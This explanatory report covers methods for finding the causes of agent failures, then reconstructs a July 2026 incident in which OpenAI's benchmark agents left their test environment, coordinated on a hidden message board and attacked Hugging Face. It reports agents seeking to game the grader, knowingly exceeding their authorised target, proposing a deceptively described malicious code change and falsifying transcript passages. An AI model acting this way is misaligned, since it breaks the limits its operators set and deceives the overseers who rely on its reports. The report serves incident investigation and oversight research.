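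| Possible problem | In a replay | In a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | No effect on the model's outputs, which come from the log | Results vary, so a single rerun proves little |
| Provider updates | No effect | A different model may answer |
| Changed tools or data | New harness code may handle the old outputs differently | The agent may receive different information |
| Side effects in the world | None, if the software blocks real tool calls | The agent may delete real records again |

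Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature zero included 80 different versions. They diverged at the 103rd token because the server's load slightly affected its arithmetic. Modified software made all 1,000 answers identical, but only the model's operator can install it. Fixing the seed may not help either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated four calls to an outside provider's model with the same text and seed, and none reproduced its original answer. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls did.

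To prevent side effects, the office company should give the agent a working copy of the database. A stand-in that only returned recorded results would fail as soon as the agent made a query that was not in the log.

Robots are harder to rerun because nobody can put a dropped carrot back exactly where it was. Investigators can use a simulator instead. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes one that saves and restores its complete physical state, so investigators can start two runs from the same state and change one thing. They would still have to show that the simulated kitchen is close enough to the real one.

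### Rerunning the office agent without the note

Suppose the company restores everything to its state just before e2, including the database, the agent's memory and the model version. It then runs the agent 20 times with the note in memory and 20 times without it. In this invented case, the agent deletes the genuine customers in 17 of the 20 runs with the note and 3 of the 20 without it.

The deletion rates are 0.85 and 0.15, so the estimated effect of the note is 0.70. The approximate 95% interval is

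0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/20 + 0.15 × 0.85/20) = 0.70 ± 0.22,

or 0.48 to 0.92. This formula is rough for such small groups. A method better suited to them, based on Wilson intervals, gives 0.40 to 0.84. Either way, the company can draw a causal edge from the note to the deletion. The three deletions without the note show that something else can also lead the agent to make this mistake.

Smaller effects need many more reruns. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

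*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²

reruns, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two deletion rates. The table assumes a rate of 85% with the note.

| Deletion rate without the note | Difference | Reruns needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.30 | 33 |
| 75% | 0.10 | About 250 |
| 80% | 0.05 | About 900 |

### Why the unchanged reruns matter

Comparing the original run only with reruns that lack the note would overstate the note's effect. The original run ended in deletion, so the estimated effect would be 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. That figure would include reruns in which the agent would not have deleted the customers even with the note.

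*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how often agents recover in this way. The study used agents that handle refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop, and asked 13 language models to correct 62 failed runs by replacing one action in each. For each proposed correction, the software restored the state before the chosen step and let the agent continue five times with the new action and five times with the original one. When the software restarted runs from randomly chosen steps without changing anything, the agent still succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points compared with continuing from the same step with the original action.

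In one run, the agent's email to a customer about late deliveries was missing or incomplete. Most of the models proposed a better email at step 43. All five continuations succeeded with Grok 4.7's version, compared with one of five using the original action. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and none of its continuations succeeded. Three of five had succeeded with the original refund, so the change probably made things worse, although five continuations are too few to be sure.

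A successful correction may not identify the original cause. Canale and Soulis accept that the most effective place to intervene may not be the earliest cause.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a weaker test, which counts a step as responsible if at least one of several proposed corrections leads to success. If an agent succeeds in 20% of unchanged reruns, three corrections that have no effect would still produce at least one success 49% of the time, and the test would wrongly count the step as responsible.

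### Choosing what to change

Removing the note also makes the agent's input shorter, which could affect the result. An investigator can check this by replacing the note with an irrelevant one of the same length. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list this replacement as one of four kinds of change. The others are correcting the false information, presenting the same words as coming from a different source, and inserting an error into a run that did not have it. In one study they cite, changing the apparent source of a false claim changed the rate at which models explicitly corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points.

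*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the removal test to search agents. It deletes one of the ten documents returned by a search, keeps everything before that step unchanged, and lets the agent continue. It attributes any later difference to the missing document alone. That inference is safe only if the agent would otherwise have repeated its earlier behaviour exactly, which is another reason to include unchanged reruns.

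An investigator who suspects a decision rather than a piece of information can have the model make that decision again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that does this and can also force an action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch models. But the model then makes all its later decisions again too. If the office agent chose its database query (e4) again, it would also write new reasoning and a new plan, and the customer records might survive for reasons unrelated to the query.

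Shah's solution is to choose the latest step at which deciding again still makes a detectable difference. In the office case, this might be the plan (e6). The outcome became fixed at this step, which may be well after the false information arrived. Mahale compared Shah's rule with a measure that keeps the original run's random numbers for all later steps. In 60 trials on an artificial four-step process, Shah's rule always chose the step that carried out the decision, while Mahale's measure chose the earlier retrieval of information in 52 of them. Mahale considers both results defensible because they answer different questions.

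A zero effect can also be misleading. Once the office agent has written its plan, it may send the same delete command every time. Letting it choose e8 again would then change nothing, even though e8 deleted the customers. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the new decision differed from the old one. If the decision never differed, the experiment has not tested the step.

### From the restored state to the original run

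The estimate of 0.70 strictly applies only to the state the company restored. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that a restored copy can behave differently from the original even when it seems perfect. They took 24 intermediate states from a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a language model. They used hashes to confirm that the restored copies were identical to the saved states. Five copies of each state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

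A computer usually takes its random numbers from a long fixed sequence, and the saved states did not include the software's position in that sequence. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position as well, every continuation matched. The final result was correct in every case because the program kept retrying failed tools, so comparing only the outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

The office company should therefore compare the restored state with the original log, as well as comparing its reruns with one another. The restored database should again return 412 rows, 40 of them archived. The model is harder to check because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, a provider may route requests to different models without the investigator's knowledge. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several research systems that rerun agents from an intermediate point, but none that reported how often an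 unchanged rerun matched the original run.

Even if the original conditions were restored perfectly, reruns would leave some doubt about what caused the outcome of a single run. With the note, the agent deleted the customers in 17 of 20 reruns. The deletion rate without the note suggests that the agent would have deleted them anyway in at most 3 of those 17. If both rates are exact, the chance that the original deletion depended on the note is at least 14/17, or about 82%.

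### Software that can fork a run

Most agents' software is not designed to return to an earlier step. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, May 2026) presents ActiveGraph, which makes this possible through a design called event sourcing. The log is the agent's primary record, and the software computes the current state by applying every logged event in order. The state is a graph of objects and relations, such as a claim linked to the document it came from.

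ActiveGraph stores each model response under a hash of the complete request. During a replay, it looks up the same hash and returns the stored response without calling the model. In strict mode, it also compares the new events with the old ones and stops at the first difference. This catches, for example, code that reads the current time or generates its own random identifiers.

To fork a run, the user chooses an event, and ActiveGraph copies the log up to that point into a new run. If the user changes step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps need no new model calls. The software can list the objects and relations that differ between the two runs. All 40 reruns could conveniently start from a fork of the office run made just before e2.

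Nakajima demonstrates these functions with an agent that researches three companies. The run produced 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and repeating it gave the same counts. This is a limited test because the demonstration uses only stored responses, not a live model. Nakajima reports no large-scale evaluation and no measurements of whether forks help anyone find the cause of a failure. ActiveGraph also cannot undo a tool's effects on the outside world.

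Each event has a "caused_by" field, which identifies the event that triggered it. The field is useful for tracing a run, but the link it records isn't a causal edge until somebody has tested it. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that a fork allows a controlled comparison but does not by itself prove a cause. Researchers still have to specify the number of repeats and consider other explanations for any difference between the runs.

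AgentGraph, the platform that extracts graphs from logs, reconstructs prompts from the log and tests how a model responds to altered versions. Wu and colleagues provide two sets of alterations: attempts to make the model break its safety rules, and matched prompts that differ only in details such as a person's gender or race. Another model can judge the answers, and the platform combines the results into one score. Another module estimates which agents, tools or relations contributed most to the changes.

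These tests could reveal a general weakness, such as unequal treatment of customers, but neither set would test the office agent's note. The tests also use reconstructed prompts, which may differ from what the model originally received. Wu and colleagues demonstrate the functions but do not report how accurately the module identifies causes.

### When removing one cause changes nothing

If a second file had repeated the note's false definition, the agent might delete the customers in 17 of 20 reruns with both sources present, 17 of 20 with either one removed, and only 3 of 20 with both removed. Removing one source at a time would not reveal their effect, so investigators should test suspicious items together as well as separately.

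Under the usual test, which lawyers call "but-for", one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a well-known example where this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw was clearly the cause, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

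The Halpern-Pearl account of actual causation, which concerns the causes of a particular event, deals with such cases by holding some facts fixed. Under Halpern's modified definition, *X* is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. Both *X* and the outcome occurred.
2. There is some set of other facts, *W*, such that changing *X* while holding *W* at its actual values prevents the outcome. The set may be empty, which gives the but-for test.
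3. No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

In the example, *W* is the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives. The same reasoning works for two agents, A and B, that both try to delete the same customer. If A's command arrives first, B's deletes nothing. If that stays fixed and A doesn't send its command, the customer is not deleted, so A's command is the cause.

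The note and the second file are a different case, because the agent read both before deciding. They meet the second condition only together. Under the modified definition, the pair is the cause, and each source is part of that cause.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern introduced a way to grade responsibility in such cases. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the degree of responsibility as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the item. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters must switch before any one supporter's vote becomes decisive, so each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each supporter's degree is 1. The note and the second file would each have a degree of 1/2.

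### Sharing an effect between agents

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide a joint effect among its contributors. Let *v*(*S*) be the amount by which disabling all the agents in a group *S* reduces the probability of harm. If the agents are disabled one by one, an agent's Shapley value is the additional reduction from disabling it, averaged over every possible order.

Suppose A and B work independently, and either would delete the customers on its own. Disabling one agent achieves nothing, but disabling the other as well prevents the harm. Each agent is disabled second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a value of (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Now suppose A has to propose a deletion and B has to approve it. Disabling either agent prevents the harm and disabling the other as well adds nothing, so the values are again 0.5 each.

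| | Either agent is enough | Both agents are needed |
|---|---|---|
| *v* for disabling A alone | 0 | 1 |
| *v* for disabling B alone | 0 | 1 |
| *v* for disabling both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Synergy residual | 1 | −1 |

The company would need different remedies in the two cases, but the Shapley values are identical. The synergy residual in the last row, which comes from Sardianos and colleagues, distinguishes them. It subtracts the agents' separate effects from the effect of disabling them all, then divides by the effect of disabling them all:

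ρ = [*v*(all) − Σ *v*(each agent alone)] / *v*(all).

Shah tested Shapley values on a small artificial model in which two steps together cause a failure. Those steps received estimates of 0.44 and 0.45, and the remaining step received almost nothing. The three estimates added up to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91. But Shah has so far validated the method only on such models, with simulated tools. The number of reruns also grows quickly with more agents. Ten agents form 1,024 possible groups, so running each group 20 times would take 20,480 reruns. Shah reduces this number by sampling only some of the possible orders of the agents.

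### Attribution laundering and graded findings

A system can also spread harmful work over interchangeable agents until disabling any one of them would not prevent the harm. Sardianos and colleagues call this attribution laundering. Suppose ten agents can all take jobs from the same queue, and agent 4 deletes the customer records. If an investigator disables agent 4 and reruns the system, another agent takes the job and the records are still deleted. The effect of disabling each agent separately is close to 0, but disabling all ten prevents the deletion, so the synergy residual is close to 1.

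To test agent 4 in HANSARD, a proposed design with independent witnesses, the investigator would make the other nine agents do nothing, as in the original run. Disabling agent 4 would then prevent the deletion, so agent 4 is a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. The report would include the number of agents the investigator had to hold fixed, in this case nine. If a limited search finds no cause, the report must state the limit, and nobody may treat the result as proof of innocence.

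A high residual is not evidence of intent, although the term "laundering" suggests it. Companies often run interchangeable agents so that work continues when one fails, and Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that this produces the same pattern. They have not yet determined what residual value should cause concern.

HANSARD limits each conclusion to what the evidence can support:

| Tier | Evidence | Strongest conclusion |
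|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account based on reading the log | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proof that it is complete and unaltered | A description of what the witness recorded |
| E2 | E1, plus reruns with a stated interval | A causal claim |
| E3 | E2, plus independent witnesses in other organisations | A claim that names a responsible party |

By these rules, the office company's experiment would not support a causal claim without a sealed record from before the incident. This requirement seems too strict for a company that only wants to fix its agent, since a difference of 0.70 is a good reason to correct the note. It is more reasonable in a court case if the company could benefit from altering its own log. Sardianos and colleagues would also withhold tier E2 when a provider may have changed the model without notice.

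### Causes and blame

The reruns support the claim that the note contributed to the deletion, but they don't establish who is at fault. The company let the agent delete records without human approval. Adding an approval step in a rerun might have prevented the deletion as reliably as removing the note, so the missing approval may also be a cause. Assigning fault requires deciding what the company should have foreseen and which precautions it owed its customers.

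Halpern distinguishes responsibility from blame, which depends on what a person knew. In one example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Halpern adds that courts may care more about what a person should have known. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient caused the death, but may not be to blame if nobody could have known of the danger.

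HANSARD therefore reports causes, shares of responsibility and accountability separately. It calculates the shares with Shapley values. For accountability, it follows the chain from each agent to the people or organisations it acted for, and takes into account what they could have foreseen and controlled. It leaves the verdict to others. Sardianos and colleagues cite an experiment in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched participants' judgements.

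The law may also require an explanation that is not causal in this sense. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which according to Mahale has applied since 2 August 2026, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, such as a refusal of credit. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. On Mahale's reading, the organisation does not have to establish which component caused the result, and it may not yet have the records to do so because the Act's logging duties have been postponed.

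## How the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was reconstructed

The office agent's run has ten events, which one person can read in a minute. Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents looking for another way to pass found a shared server on which they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief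 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives these figures and the most detailed public account of what the agents did.

The agents had already found a way to work out the answers to their tasks, but in their written reasoning they assumed that ExploitGym's scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. Many joined the attack hoping to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

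### What Hugging Face and outsiders could establish

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several alerts together pointed to an intrusion. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline. The company used its own logs and logs that the agents had left on an outside computing service to recover about 17,600 actions by the attackers, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. It grouped these into about 6,280 clusters. According to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 44% of the actions took place on 11 July. nteract's *The Machine Semiosphere* (2026) points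 out that the recovered record is not a complete count and that some of the actions may have failed.

These records were well suited to establishing what the attackers had done to the company's systems, which was its most urgent question, but less informative about who the attackers were and what they wanted. Hugging Face wrote of "the agent" in the singular and inferred that it had come to steal the benchmark's solutions. Investigators with access to transcripts later found hundreds of agents, and nearly all those whose motives they examined were interested in the scorer. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

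Outsiders could also examine some of the evidence, because the agents had stored tools and stolen files in public repositories on Hugging Face. The security company HiddenLayer listed 544 objects in two of these repositories, retrieved 510, and published its findings on 31 July in *Dead Drops in Public* (2026). The files included the complete records of an earlier security evaluation by an AI agent, with the verifier's feedback, which supports the view that the agents wanted help with a test. But many of the tools went well beyond that purpose, and HiddenLayer concluded that nothing in the files distinguished these agents from an attacker with much broader aims.

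The uploads cover only eight and a half hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. They are still a useful check on the timing, because HiddenLayer took the upload times from its own monitoring. The last upload was at 01:38 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues estimate that a large share of the agents on the message board suddenly stopped running at around 01:30.

### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI had the most complete evidence, including the transcripts, the message board, its own servers' logs and the models. Its technical report covers about two months and came out on 26 August, the same day as the outside study. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the behaviour had emerged in May and called the incident a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face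 breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

OpenAI argues in its report that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is hard for outsiders to verify. Wijk and colleagues thought OpenAI's cybersecurity filters, which were off during the tests, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But assessing this was outside their remit, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

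### The study by METR and Redwood Research

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra to OpenAI's offices, where they and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI and the team had agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, cooperation between agents, and ExploitGym's role.

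The researchers' first main source was a copy of the message board. The storage area that the agents used held about 20 million files and folders, and about 1.2 million of these began with the two letters that marked the agents' messages. Most were fragments of files, which the researchers put together to recover more than 70,000 separate messages and files.

The second source was the set of about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited written reasoning. OpenAI had selected most of them by searching for the name of the message board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that Wijk and colleagues call HPIM, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. HPIM is apparently the model OpenAI calls IM1, which *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) describes as driving most of the activity.

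### Sorting the messages

The agents wrote in a compressed style. The first message on the main board was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The sender was asking for ideas because no other part of the target program used the flawed code's output.

Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages with regular expressions, rules that match patterns in text. For example, they counted a message that began with HELP or ASK as a question or request. The table gives the results for 7 to 13 July.

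| Category | Typical openings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Information or ideas | INFO, ANSWER, IDEA | 37,386 |
| Question or request | ASK, HELP | 19,261 |
| Result | RESULT, DONE | 6,716 |
| File | FILE, often split into hundreds of pieces | 5,161 |
| Coordination | HOLD, PLAN, VETO | 3,810 |
| Automated log | Various | 3,115 |

Another 75,169 entries matched none of the rules, and most were probably pieces of files. AI agents wrote the details of most of the rules, and the researchers are not fully confident that every rule works as intended.

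A message's opening words do not show which project it belonged to, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. For every context window, it picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. Matching the two lists revealed the sender, readers and some context for many messages. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work, which the researchers merged into a few broad groups. They combined two of the groups because the model could not reliably tell them apart.

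### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Sometimes, however, an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date. The researchers used these moments as fixed points and spread the entries between them evenly. If an agent saw the time *t*₁, and then saw the time *t*₂ after *n* more entries, the estimated time of entry *k* after the first is

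*t* = *t*₁ + (*k*/*n*)(*t*₂ − *t*₁).

Suppose an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again 40 entries later at 10:20. The tenth entry would get the time 10:05, even if the agent spent most of the 20 minutes waiting for one slow command.

To test the method, the researchers hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. This test favours the method because agents tended to check the time repeatedly within short periods, so most hidden times had close neighbours. OpenAI also supplied the correct times of 20 actions. Compared with these, the times that agents had seen were accurate to within seconds, and the estimates between them to within a few minutes.

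The graphs of the attack show activity hour by hour, so errors of this size barely affect them. The errors matter more when two agents had the same idea at about the same time and the investigator wants to know which had it first. In one case, a classifier flagged an event that seemed to have happened before the message board existed. The researchers suspected a wrong time, a transcript in the wrong order, or a classifier error.

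### Tracing messages and assignments

To check whether important agents were missing from their transcripts, the researchers also took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93 messages. For six others it found the likely author but not the action, usually because part of the transcript was missing. It could not trace the last one.

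Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 does not quite support "well over", since the 95% confidence interval for 99 successes out of 100 runs from about 95% to 99.8%. Many of the transcripts have gaps, so Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity.

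The same matching of senders and readers showed who had given work to whom. One agent, PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. (The brackets replace a part of the name that OpenAI redacted.) Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to other agents. The researchers traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

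The web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues presents these assignments as a tree. Another diagram shows how a project to learn about the scorer passed from the agent that suggested it, through several agents that led it in turn, to the volunteer that obtained a piece of information. These diagrams are the closest the study comes to a graph of events, but their edges show data flow rather than causation.

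### What the agents wanted

To find out why agents joined the attack, the researchers examined the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. AI agents read these transcripts and labelled the reasons in the written reasoning. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
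| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Open-ended exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI agents doing the labelling had to choose one main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. This makes it plausible that the attack was mainly about the scorer, but the conclusion is not very firm because Wijk and colleagues often found it hard to separate the two reasons and did not have time to check the labels carefully. The labels also depend on written reasoning, which can leave out what determined an action.

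The transcripts are better evidence of whether the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. In July, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models may not have considered their behaviour cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline and thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many of the agents' statements contradict Fortune's suggestion. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found many similar statements and no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task, although they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

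### How the conclusions changed

The team had originally planned a single visit of two days. Its understanding changed a great deal after that.

| Visit | Evidence | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries at first; about 200 more transcripts and the full board later, the board only on the last day | Too little time for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts and the full board | First estimates of times and first traced messages; these showed that the transcripts held only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack |
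| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had | Nearly complete coverage; the team could follow projects from one agent to the next |

The word "PHASEONE" appeared often in the messages and in the agents' reasoning, and the researchers first took it for a phase of one of the large projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to PHASEONE[big]. This agent had taken over the research of the agent that founded the board and had become one of the board's main organisers.

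The researchers had also been unsure whether a name on the board always referred to the same agent. With the larger set of transcripts, they could trace nearly any message to its author, and found that the names were usually consistent.

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which probably favoured agents that carried out the attack over agents that had organised the earlier work. The later search for the board's name was simpler and missed less. Some findings in the final report still rest on the first, smaller set because the team had no time to repeat every analysis.

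### AI analysts

The three researchers could not have read all the transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. The researchers ran 12 searches over the full set, each for one type of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack or helping other agents. For each context window, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a summary. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages in total, more than the researchers had time to read.

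The AI analysts made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk told The New York Times that the analysis was above all "very credulous". The AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst failed to say clearly that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too severe.

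Mistakes of this kind would make the agents look better than they were, so the report's low counts for some kinds of misconduct deserve particular caution. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have detected any. Having another developer's model repeat part of the work would have been a sensible check. If the transcripts could not leave OpenAI's offices, an open model running there might have done this.

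The researchers checked some of the work by hand, though Greenblatt still jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". They believe that a similar study without AI would have been infeasible in the time available.

### What the study did not test

Apart from the tree and the diagrams, Wijk and colleagues do not report building any provenance graph, computing a backward slice, rerunning the agents or examining a model's internals. They could not query HPIM because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either.

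The study's causal claims therefore come from reading the records. One is that the impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, which then led them to the message board. This fits the transcripts well, since the agents often mention that their tasks are impossible. A proper test would run many copies of the same agents on solvable and impossible tasks and compare how often they look for the board. Such a test might have been possible with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would have revealed little about the model behind 95% of the attack.

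Wijk and colleagues also believe that the agents together achieved things that even a very long-lived single agent could not have. They acknowledge that it is hard to know how difficult these achievements were without further experiments.

### Missing and unreliable records

Some evidence was lost before anyone knew it would matter. Agents were already leaving messages on the same server in June, but after an outage on 4 July, OpenAI replaced the server with a fresh copy, which erased the earlier messages. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

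OpenAI copied the main message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Agents had gained control of the system that ran the server by 19 July, so they could have altered the board first. The researchers think this unlikely but cannot rule it out. The copy also does not cover the other places where the agents communicated. Many transcripts have gaps because an agent's working environment had restarted and lost its latest activity. The small falsified passages mentioned earlier appeared in at least 96 transcripts, and the researchers may have missed subtler ones.

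OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the team's private version. As a result, many of the published passages are paraphrases. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used HPIM. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI made no other redactions important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

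### METR's proposal and the terms of access

In July, before the study began, METR proposed that AI companies systematically record incidents of this kind and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish what the agents did and how their reasoning developed. They would also look for root causes, such as whether particular training had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The table compares the proposal with the study at OpenAI.

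| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face study |
|---|---|
| Run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to HPIM, and no reported reruns |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes | Outside the agreed scope |
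| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR had accepted that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and the study did so. But it could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Although his own chief scientist had taken part in the study, Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, argued in the Indian Express article that it covered only a small part of what had happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably better evidence of how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI, rejected the idea that commercial secrets justify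 limiting the scope in this way. She said outside experts can examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property.

OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers and supported the publication of their report. It called the collaboration an important precedent and promised to use what it had learned to better support future investigations. It had also twice invited the team back and supplied much more data when the first set was inadequate.

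Wijk and colleagues also praised OpenAI's openness. They noted, however, that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants to require companies to report such incidents. He told The New York Times that he believed the attack was unprecedented but could not be certain, because reporting is still voluntary.

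## Whether these tools help investigators

Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face mostly from transcripts, and AI agents did most of the reading. Nobody knows whether a provenance graph would have helped them reach better answers, or the same answers sooner. To find out, researchers would have to give the same evidence to many investigators, vary the tools and compare the results.

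A tool helps if investigators using it find the true cause more often or more quickly, or judge better how far to trust their own conclusions. Suppose one person studies a clear graph of the office agent's run for ten minutes and confidently blames the backup check, while another spends an hour with the plain log and finds the true cause, the false note. Only the second person has helped the company, though the first may well have enjoyed the work more. Enjoyment affects whether people will use a tool, and it is much easier to measure than whether their conclusions are true.

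### Behaviour graphs compared with videos

Bauer and colleagues tested their behaviour graphs, which merge many runs of a robot into one graph, with 18 participants. The participants had to decide which new demonstrations would most improve the robot's training. This usually requires some idea of why the robot fails, but they did not have to name the cause of a failure.

Each participant examined 60 runs of each of three tasks. In one task, the robot set a table, and its training data had left out one position of a milk carton. In another, it prepared a tray, and most failures came from imprecise grasps. The third was the long cooking task with the ladle and vegetables. The order of the tasks was random. Participants used the graph for one of their first two tasks and a video browser for the other. The browser showed six runs at a time from two cameras, and participants could filter the runs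 by success or failure. For their last task, they used whichever of the two they preferred.

To score the decisions, the researchers had already collected 30 demonstrations for every option, retrained the robot on each set and measured its success rate. A participant's "regret" was the difference in success rate between the best option and the one they chose. Participants also rated their experience from 0 to 100. The table gives averages adjusted for the task, its place in the order and the participant's experience.

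| Measure | Graph | Videos | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived temporal demand | 38.7 | 64.8 | −26.1 (−38.4 to −14.0) |
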